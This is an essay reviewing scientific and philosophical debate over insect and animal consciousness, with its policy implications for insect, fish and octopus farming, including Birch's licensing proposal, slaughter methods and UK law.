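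How strongly a marker indicates consciousness depends on context. York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness* reports the researchers' example of language, which is a marker of certain kinds of conscious thought and emotion in humans. Because large language models can simulate human conversation, the researchers do not consider language alone strong evidence of consciousness in nonhuman systems. They also call for non-invasive methods and more research on experiences other than pain, such as joy.

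### Blindsight and the limits of behaviour

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau criticised the declaration in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (The Transmitter, 2024). He mainly objects that the organisers define consciousness as subjective experience but offer evidence of flexible behaviour, such as learning, memory and problem-solving. He points out that an experience can be fleeting and have little effect on thought, and that flexible behaviour can occur without experience.

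Lau's main example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet they can guess what is there, avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats. One patient who reported being completely blind walked down a long corridor and steered around the barriers. Lau adds that decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Birch wrote to him that experience and the capacity for flexible behaviour are different concepts but may turn out to be the same thing, or at least closely related.

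Blindsight shows that complex behaviour does not prove experience. The organisers had already accepted this, writing in the background document that it would be inappropriate to talk of "proof" or "certainty". To show that the behaviour is not even evidence, Lau would need to show that it is just as likely without experience. Blindsight does not show that, because it is a rare result of brain injury in people who are otherwise conscious. The objection is stronger against the first claim than against the second, because "strong scientific support" requires behaviour that would be much less likely without experience, and no one knows how to measure the difference.

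Birch's theory-light strategy addressed blindsight more directly than most of the ten examples did, because it looks for abilities that humans seem to lose when they perceive something unconsciously. The closest of the ten is an experiment in which crows learned to signal whether they had seen a faint light. Activity in one brain region matched the crows' signals, even when these differed from what the experimenters had shown them.

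Gutfreund (2024) replies in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* that the crows reported a decision and not an experience. Any animal that must choose based on a faint signal will sometimes make different choices about the same stimulus, and something in its brain must differ when it does. Researchers have found similar activity in other species without claiming to have found consciousness.

Gutfreund also criticises an experiment on rhesus monkeys that resembles the masking test Birch proposed for bees. A square flashed on one side of a screen just before a target appeared on the other side. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to look away from it and found the target faster than with no square. When it lasted only 17 milliseconds, they glanced towards it and found the target more slowly. Humans responded the same way to each flash, and reported seeing the long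 one but not the short one. The experimenters concluded that monkeys, too, consciously perceive only the longer flash.

Gutfreund considers this reasoning circular, because it assumes that an animal that responds as a human does also feels as a human does. He concludes that science can never settle which animals are conscious. Lau hopes for better methods of measuring consciousness. But the experimenters can make a weaker claim than the one Gutfreund attacks. They need only argue that when humans and other animals show the same pattern of success and failure, the cause is probably the same, and that only humans can tell us what that cause feels like.

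### Birch's trialogue

Birch defends this kind of inference in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025), a conversation between three characters. An earlier version, from July 2024, had only two speakers and did not mention blindsight. In the new version, which cites Lau, Skepticus raises blindsight, Credulus thinks animal feelings are obvious, and Moderus looks for a middle way.

Moderus first considers why other people report having experiences. They might be faking all their reports, or using the same words as he does for inner processes that feel like nothing, or they might have experiences much like his own. He prefers the last explanation because it is simple and requires no mysterious difference between him and everyone else. He thinks the same reasoning applies to children too young to talk and to a dog excitedly chasing a ball. He accepts that blindsight exists, but argues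 that it gives us no reason to think that unfelt emotions generally drive human behaviour, so it would be odd to attribute them to dogs.

This is a good argument about dogs, but it is weaker for bees. Dogs have brains built on the same plan as ours, and much of their behaviour is familiar. The insect brain has a very different structure, so it would not be mysterious if bees differed from us in this respect. Birch's case for insects therefore depends on the experiments on trade-offs and memory, and on the comparison between the central complex and the midbrain.

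Skepticus replies that science has stricter standards than everyday life. Before using a cause to explain something, scientists should have independent evidence that the cause exists and can produce the effect. Darwin, for example, showed what selective breeding could do before he appealed to natural selection. Skepticus says conscious experience fails this test because some philosophers doubt that it exists and others think it has no effect on behaviour.

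Moderus answers with first-person evidence. He knows that he has experiences and that he returned to the Musée d'Orsay because he had enjoyed an earlier visit. Skepticus thinks psychology made progress by excluding such evidence. Birch once agreed, but now thinks introspection can provide tentative evidence if researchers treat it cautiously.

First-person evidence is strong evidence against the claim that nobody feels anything, but it is less decisive about what feelings cause. If an unconscious process always accompanied Birch's enjoyment and alone caused his decision to return, the decision would have seemed exactly the same to him. Even if his enjoyment did cause the decision, that would not show that a bee must feel something to choose a feeder.

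Moderus's last argument draws on William James. Scientists usually worry more about accepting a falsehood than about missing a truth, but if many animals are conscious, refusing to study the question could have serious consequences. This is a good reason to fund research and take precautions, but it does not make it more likely that a bee feels something. The argument therefore supports the declaration's moral claim better than its claims about evidence.

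### Agreement and its effects on research

Lau also objects to the declaration's reference to "wide agreement". He points out that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux doubts that even rodents are conscious, and says it is unclear that there is strong support for consciousness in birds. Birch himself lists LeDoux, Lau, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and the philosopher Peter Carruthers among reasonable sceptics. The signatures show that many specialists accept the declaration, but not what proportion do, because nobody counted those who declined to sign. A survey that invited sceptics to answer would be better evidence.

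Lau fears that claiming a consensus too early will discourage work on better measures and damage the field's reputation. He says the message in the media was that experts had declared insects conscious, and that earlier statements about fish sentience reportedly made research funding harder to get. Andrews hopes the declaration will instead lead more scientists to study consciousness in the species they work on. Neither gives figures to support these predictions. Lau is right about the risk of exaggeration, but the declaration's second claim is only that insect consciousness is a realistic possibility.

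### When markers are missing

Supporters of the marker method disagree about what to conclude when an animal lacks markers. Birch's team wrote in 2022 that if good research finds one indicator of sentience but shows that the others are absent, sentience is unlikely. Andrews thinks missing markers are not evidence either way. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding compares markers, as Andrews sees them, to a metal detector that cannot pick up titanium and so can show that metal is present but not that it is absent.

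Branding traces the dispute to how each side chooses its markers. Andrews begins with the features that lead people to recognise minds in one another, which may be a poor guide to minds in spiders or bees. Birch begins with what consciousness helps humans do. On this approach, an animal that cannot do those things is less likely to be conscious. Branding objects that consciousness might serve different functions in different animals, much as keratin forms scales in reptiles and fur in mammals. The dispute is still mostly theoretical for insects, because reviewers have found hardly any markers that insects clearly lack.

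The nematode *C. elegans* raises the opposite problem, since markers can also make it look conscious. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews sees three options: accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the last, and proposes that until there is a secure theory, researchers assume all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs. Birch chooses the second, arguing that the worm's response to hunger is not a real motivational trade-off. Andrews's view seems to conflict with the article on the marker method that she wrote with Birch and Sebo, although she could hold that markers provide some evidence without settling the question.

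### Objections to the question itself

Two days after the launch, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami wrote a one-page parody, *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024). He argues that the signatories have a confused concept of consciousness, which derives from Descartes's mistaken idea that colours and sounds exist in the mind. Without that concept, he thinks, they can coherently claim only that animals have sensations and can see and hear, which is obvious and already calls for humane treatment.

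Ben-Yami asserts that Descartes's reasons were flawed but doesn't have the space to show it. His objection also leaves the main question about insects open. Someone who rejects Descartes's account of colour can still wonder whether a burned foot hurts an ant. The answer is not obvious, since entomologists have long disagreed about it.

Other critics think animal welfare shouldn't depend on settling questions about consciousness. Credulus, in Birch's trialogue, calls it a huge mistake to make empathy wait for scientific approval. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins would define good welfare as being healthy and having what one wants, without mentioning consciousness. Birch (2022) replies in *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?* that definitions involving consciousness better capture why welfare matters morally. With Dawkins's definition, people could assess an insect's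 welfare now, but they still would not know whether the insect could suffer.

In Kimmela's *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Lori Marino, a signatory who studies animal intelligence, makes the more practical complaint that many signatories still do research that harms animals they consider likely to be conscious. She wants people to act on existing findings even if some questions remain unanswered. In 2001 she and Diana Reiss reported that two captive dolphins recognised themselves in mirrors. Both dolphins later died young, and Marino gave up research on captive dolphins and whales because of what she had learned about them.

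Experiments in which researchers injected octopuses with acid or touched bees' antennae with a hot probe show what she means. The declaration's moral claim applies to these experiments as much as to farms. Birch still thinks more evidence is necessary, and Moderus explains that anyone who supports precautions should also support gathering the evidence needed to choose them well.

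## What precaution requires in insect and fish farming

If insects can suffer, it may seem that people should give up driving, which kills insects in large numbers, and stop using pesticides. Some people find these conclusions so absurd that they deny insects can suffer. The philosopher Peter Carruthers took a related view in 2007. He accepted that invertebrates have beliefs, desires and simple plans, but said it was a "fixed point" for him that they make no direct moral claims on humans. He suspected that most ordinary people would agree.

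Carruthers thought it absurd that people could have duties to invertebrates, and he took this as a reason to doubt that people have direct duties to any nonhuman animal, including apes. He did not think that having a backbone makes the moral difference, so his argument gives little support to protecting dogs while ignoring bees.

Birch instead takes as his fixed starting point the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings. He expects any informed group of citizens, anywhere in the world, to set some limits on how people may treat animals. He would let such a group test Carruthers's claim about ordinary people. If a citizens' panel decided after careful discussion that people may torture octopuses without limit, Birch would accept the force of that verdict for public policy, though not for his own life.

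### Four tests of proportionality

The duty leaves open which suffering is gratuitous and how much people should give up to prevent it. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to settle this by putting each proposed precaution through four tests:

1. It must be permissible in principle, which means compatible with human rights law and with the panel's shared moral values. Few proposals fail at this stage.
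2. It must be adequate. It should reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as far as any permissible measure could.
3. It must be reasonably necessary, imposing no costs or harms beyond what an adequate response requires.
4. It must be consistent. Any difference in how policy treats two groups of animals needs a basis in evidence, and a break with past policy needs a reason. The measure also must not create a new threat so serious that people would want to undo it.

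Birch thinks a panel would probably reject bans on driving and pesticides as not reasonably necessary. But pesticides still raise a welfare problem. H. J. B. Howe estimated that about 100 trillion insects are on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time, and many pesticides kill slowly. A panel might well ask farmers to choose products that cause less suffering if anyone knew which those were, but hardly anyone has studied the question.

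### The problem of larvae

Insect farms mainly raise black soldier flies, yellow mealworm beetles and house crickets. Farmers kill nearly all the flies and beetles as larvae and let a few mature to breed. Birch's argument for treating all adult insects as sentience candidates therefore doesn't cover most of the animals on these farms.

The central complex is the main reason for distinguishing larvae from adults. A fruit fly larva has a recognisable central complex by its third and last larval stage, but the structure develops much further during metamorphosis. This is weak evidence about farmed species, since black soldier fly larvae go through six stages and mealworms go through between nine and 24. Birch thinks the evidence about larvae is too thin to base precautions on, but admits that where to draw that line is a matter of judgement.

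Birch is more confident about comparisons between life stages. An adult is more likely to be sentient than a larva, and a larva close to metamorphosis is more likely to be sentient than a younger one. Killing larvae earlier would therefore reduce the chance that each one is sentient, but Birch points out that younger larvae are smaller, so a farm would need more of them. If farmers killed larvae at half the usual weight, they would need about twice as many for the same amount of protein. The expected number of sentient animals killed would then fall only if the chance that each one was sentient fell by more than half. Each larva would also have a shorter life, which matters if conditions on the farm cause more suffering than the slaughter does.

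Birch argues that the industry should pay for the missing research, because otherwise a company that suspects its animals can suffer has a reason not to find out. He compares this to the rule that drug companies fund trials of their own products. Meanwhile, he and Lars Chittka have begun a project on the welfare needs of crickets and black soldier fly larvae.

### How licensing would work

Birch's main proposal is a licensing scheme for new farms that raise fish, cephalopods, decapods or insects. It would cover animals classed as investigation priorities as well as sentience candidates, so it would include larvae.

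A company would need a licence to sell its products, which in the UK could come from the environment department, Defra. If the industry already had a recognised code of good practice for the species, the company would promise to follow it. Otherwise, the company would pay for one, but the licensing authority would choose the independent experts who wrote it. The experts would have full access to the company's methods and could require changes to them. The company would then accept inspections to check that it was following the code. It could ask the authority to remove commercially sensitive details before publishing the code.

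Birch wants companies to pay for the code but not write it, because he doesn't trust them to judge their own methods. He has heard people in the shellfish industry defend eyestalk ablation (removing a female shrimp's eyestalk to make her breed) by saying there is no "proof" that it causes suffering. That standard would allow any existing practice to continue indefinitely.

Companies could object that the experts might demand unaffordable changes. A shrimp breeder told to stop eyestalk ablation might reply that copying the few farms that manage without it would be too risky. Critics could also say that the scheme would stifle innovation or drive companies to countries with lower standards. Birch answers that governments should encourage innovation that doesn't put animal welfare at serious risk, so it is no great loss if the scheme discourages some other kinds. He would involve citizens' panels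 in designing the scheme, but not in decisions on individual licences.

The code itself would be a small expense for a large farm. Birch expects one to cost tens of thousands of pounds, which is less than 1% of the €15 million cost of a factory that the Finnish company Volare opened in October 2026 (Tech.eu, *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory*, 2026). Any changes that experts required could cost far more. Relocation abroad is also a real possibility, but a government could reduce the incentive by requiring the same licence for imports.

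### A ban or a licence?

Birch suspects that a ban on insect farming would be disproportionate, and the four tests help show what that judgment depends on. A ban is permissible in principle, since nobody has an absolute right to farm insects. It is also adequate, at least within the country that imposes it, because it removes the risk. It is reasonably necessary only if no milder measure would reduce the risk enough.

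Birch's explicit objection to banning insect farming is that anyone who accepts farming mammals and birds under certain welfare standards should, for consistency, accept insect farming under equivalent standards. This won't persuade someone who would close chicken farms too. A ban could also put fish, which are sentience candidates, at new risk if feed producers replaced insects with fishmeal.

Licensing does well on three of the tests. It violates no one's rights, is less burdensome than a ban and treats insects more like other farmed animals. It does less well on adequacy, because experts can't write a good code for animals whose needs nobody understands, and no one has shown that a profitable farm can give insects decent lives. If research showed that profitable farms couldn't, licensing would not be enough and the case for a ban would be much stronger.

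Birch thinks octopus farming is already in this position. Octopuses are mostly solitary and become aggressive near each other. Their soft skin is easily injured, and under stress they sometimes eat their own arms. A code that addressed these problems would require a separate tank for each animal, with shelter and things to explore, and no business could afford this on a large scale. Octopuses also eat other sea animals, so farming them would not help to produce protein sustainably. Birch therefore considers a ban proportionate. Washington State and California have banned the practice, and LSE's *Seeing animals differently* (2025) credits his team's 2021 review with contributing to both bans.

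### Feeding and slaughter on insect farms

In *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world* (November 2024), Birch urged British insect farmers to adopt a shared code. The industry had no common welfare standards, although the major companies had begun to claim that their own standards were high.

Birch's simplest request is that farms give sugar solution to adult black soldier flies, which usually starve to death after breeding. Many people in the industry seem to believe that the adults don't need food, but the flies have working mouths and digestive systems, and observers have seen them feeding on nectar in the wild. The case for feeding them is stronger than any case about larvae, because they are adults and the evidence for pain in flies was relatively strong in the 2022 review of insect pain.

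Slaughter affects far more animals. Birch reports that companies microwave larvae in bulk for up to 15 minutes, roast them in hot sand for up to 30 minutes, or bake them in a low oven for up to 24 hours. Laboratory researchers usually prefer liquid nitrogen, which kills a single small insect very quickly. Industrial grinding also kills most larvae quickly, but some may get stuck in the machine. A report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommended freezing as one way to reduce suffering, but standard freezers work slowly.

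Birch's book proposes banning slaughter methods that needlessly prolong or intensify suffering, such as boiling animals alive without stunning them first. The ban would apply only to sentience candidates, so it doesn't strictly cover larvae, but a licensing code for larva farms could fill the gap by specifying how to kill the animals. Birch's 2024 article goes further and finds "no good reason" to accept slow methods for insects that people would reject for larger animals. However, uncertainty about whether larvae are sentient is a reason to demand less of their farmers than of pig farmers, so the argument for faster slaughter is stronger if the change is cheap.

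Birch recommends electrically stunning crabs and lobsters, then quickly destroying their nervous centres with a blade or spike before boiling them, because nobody can be sure that stunning makes them unconscious. He would also require training for workers, perhaps for a single day. In LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026), Birch said that the British government had announced it would ban boiling lobsters alive, and that he had met less resistance than he expected, probably because the case was so clear.

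### Fish

Birch already counts all adult fishes as sentience candidates, so the main reason for caution about larvae doesn't apply to them. But companies farm far more species of fish than have codes of good practice, and what suits one species may not suit another. Under Birch's scheme, a new farm raising a species without a code would have to pay for one.

British law protects fish unevenly. Meredith and Hawkins (2026), in an opinion for the UK's Animal Sentience Committee, point out that the Animal Welfare Act covers all vertebrates but that England's regulations on farmed animals exclude fish. The law on veterinary surgery also excludes fish, so people who are not vets can diagnose illness in fish and anaesthetise them as often as every week to check for disease. The government's Animal Welfare Committee (2026) is reviewing the welfare of farmed fish before slaughter and plans to review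 decapods later.

Birch's detailed advice on slaughter concerns crabs and lobsters, but his proposal to ban needlessly cruel methods also covers fish. Norwegian companies use machine learning to spot lice on farmed salmon early and prevent outbreaks. Birch told LSE that such tools could improve welfare on a large scale, but that good regulation was needed to stop the improvements coming "at a terrible cost".

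Fish farms are among the main buyers of insect meal, so a welfare policy that covered only the fish would leave out the far more numerous insects in their food.

### An industry smaller than the forecasts

Birch's call for early regulation assumed that insect farming would grow quickly. Jeff Sebo and Jason Schukraft, both critics of the industry, predicted it would become 50 times larger within a decade. In 2021 Rabobank suggested that the market could grow from about 10,000 tonnes a year to 500,000 by 2030, according to Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*. Some forecasts were much higher.

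Growth on that scale now looks unlikely. The French mealworm company Ÿnsect had raised more than $600 million (AgTechNavigator, *French insect farming pioneer Ynsect faces collapse*, 2025), but in December 2025 a court ordered its shutdown and the sale of its assets (AgTechNavigator, *Ÿnsect’s collapse raises big questions*, 2025). Bambridge-Sutton, in *Insect protein* (2026), blames the sector's troubles on high costs, weak demand and consumers' disgust, and sees more promise in animal feed and pet food. But Biteau, Bry-Chevalier and colleagues argued in *Insect-based livestock feeds are unlikely to become economically viable* (2024) that insect meal cost too much to compete with fishmeal and soy, and saw little sign that it would soon become cheaper.

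However, the industry is still building plants. Volare's Finnish plant has a planned capacity of 5,000 tonnes of protein meal, according to AgFunderNews' *Insect ag recalibrates after a brutal shakeout*. Reaching Rabobank's figure would take 100 plants of that size. The Dutch company Protix has shelved a plant in Poland and is turning to Southeast Asia, where land, labour and energy cost less and insects may be fed a wider range of waste.

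These moves make the objection about relocation more serious, even though the companies are not moving to escape welfare rules. A British code would do nothing for larvae in Malaysia unless it also applied to imports. The European Union's rules on what farmed insects may eat are a precedent. Cédric Auriol of the French producer Agronutris told AgFunderNews that imported insect products must meet the same standards.

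The environmental case for insect farming also looks weaker. Birch gives sustainability as one reason to permit insect farming cautiously while banning octopus farming. The hope was that insects would turn food waste into feed, but EU rules prevent farms from giving them food that consumers have thrown away. *Have the environmental benefits of insect farming been overstated?*, a 2025 review, reports that most studies of the environmental effects were done on a small scale, and that several found insect feed and pet food can do more environmental harm than conventional products. If the benefits turn out to be small, society would lose less from a ban, and Birch would have to rely more on his argument about consistency.

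### Insects in laboratories

Experiments on insects raise the same question on a smaller scale. Crump and colleagues, including Birch, propose adapting for insects the "3Rs" that guide research on vertebrates: replace, reduce and refine.

Teachers could replace part of a student's collection of dead insects with photographs. Researchers could use only as many insects as they need to detect an effect, give anaesthetics before invasive procedures and kill the animals humanely. The article also warns against a general policy of replacing vertebrates with insects. Such a policy makes sense if insects feel nothing, but if they can suffer, it could move the suffering to a larger number of animals.

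These proposals are voluntary. The British law that requires licences for painful experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods, but not insects or even decapods. Many of the proposals would also make experiments more reliable, so researchers who doubt that insects feel pain may still have reason to adopt them.

### Who decides when the evidence is strong enough?

Ministers can add animals to the Sentience Act, but no procedure sets out when they should consider doing so. Meredith and Hawkins recommend a clear process for reviewing new evidence. They mention growing debate about whether some insects and arachnids are sentient, and about the stages of development at which animals are sentient.

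On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals made the same request in an open letter to two Defra ministers. They also asked the government to extend other animal welfare laws to the animals that the Sentience Act already recognises. Veit (2026) reproduces the letter in *Breaking News*. Its first signatory is Andrew Crump, a co-author of the 2021 review. The letter cites the New York Declaration in support, but replaces the declaration's term "conscious experience" with "sentience".

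According to Meredith and Hawkins, the Animal Welfare Act allows ministers to add invertebrates but excludes larval forms. If ministers added insects and kept that exclusion, the Act would protect the few flies that farms keep for breeding but not the larvae they sell.

Birch would divide the work of choosing precautions between experts and a citizens' panel. The experts tell the panel how much each measure would reduce the risk and how confident they are. The panel decides what level of risk is acceptable and which burdens are justified. Birch would not leave these decisions to ethicists, because he thinks a democracy should resolve moral conflicts democratically.

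West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, objects that Birch's framework still leaves important moral judgements to scientists who don't answer to the public. Birch relies on scientists to reach a meta-consensus before a panel considers precautions. That means they agree on which views are reasonable, even if they disagree about which one is right. But Birch acknowledges that whether a possibility would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement.

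The British government uses a scale that reserves the phrase "realistic possibility" for probabilities of at least 40%. Birch thinks this threshold is too high. Two scientists could agree that a mealworm has a 15% chance of being sentient but disagree about whether that is a realistic possibility, and the public would have no say in settling the disagreement.

The policies Birch has influenced so far have also drawn more on expert advice than on citizens' panels. He told LSE that policy often comes first and public understanding later, and that "we can't always afford to wait for it". That is a fair defence of banning live boiling, since few people support the practice once they know the evidence. It is less convincing for insect larvae, where the evidence is thin and a wrong decision in either direction could do serious harm.

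West suggests replacing the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, an established method of collecting expert opinions that makes the value judgements in them explicit. Scientists could each estimate the chance that larvae are sentient, and a panel could decide how high a chance justifies action. The estimates might vary widely, since Birch is right that nobody agrees on these probabilities. But the panel could take that disagreement into account, whereas a single verdict that larvae fall short would hide it.
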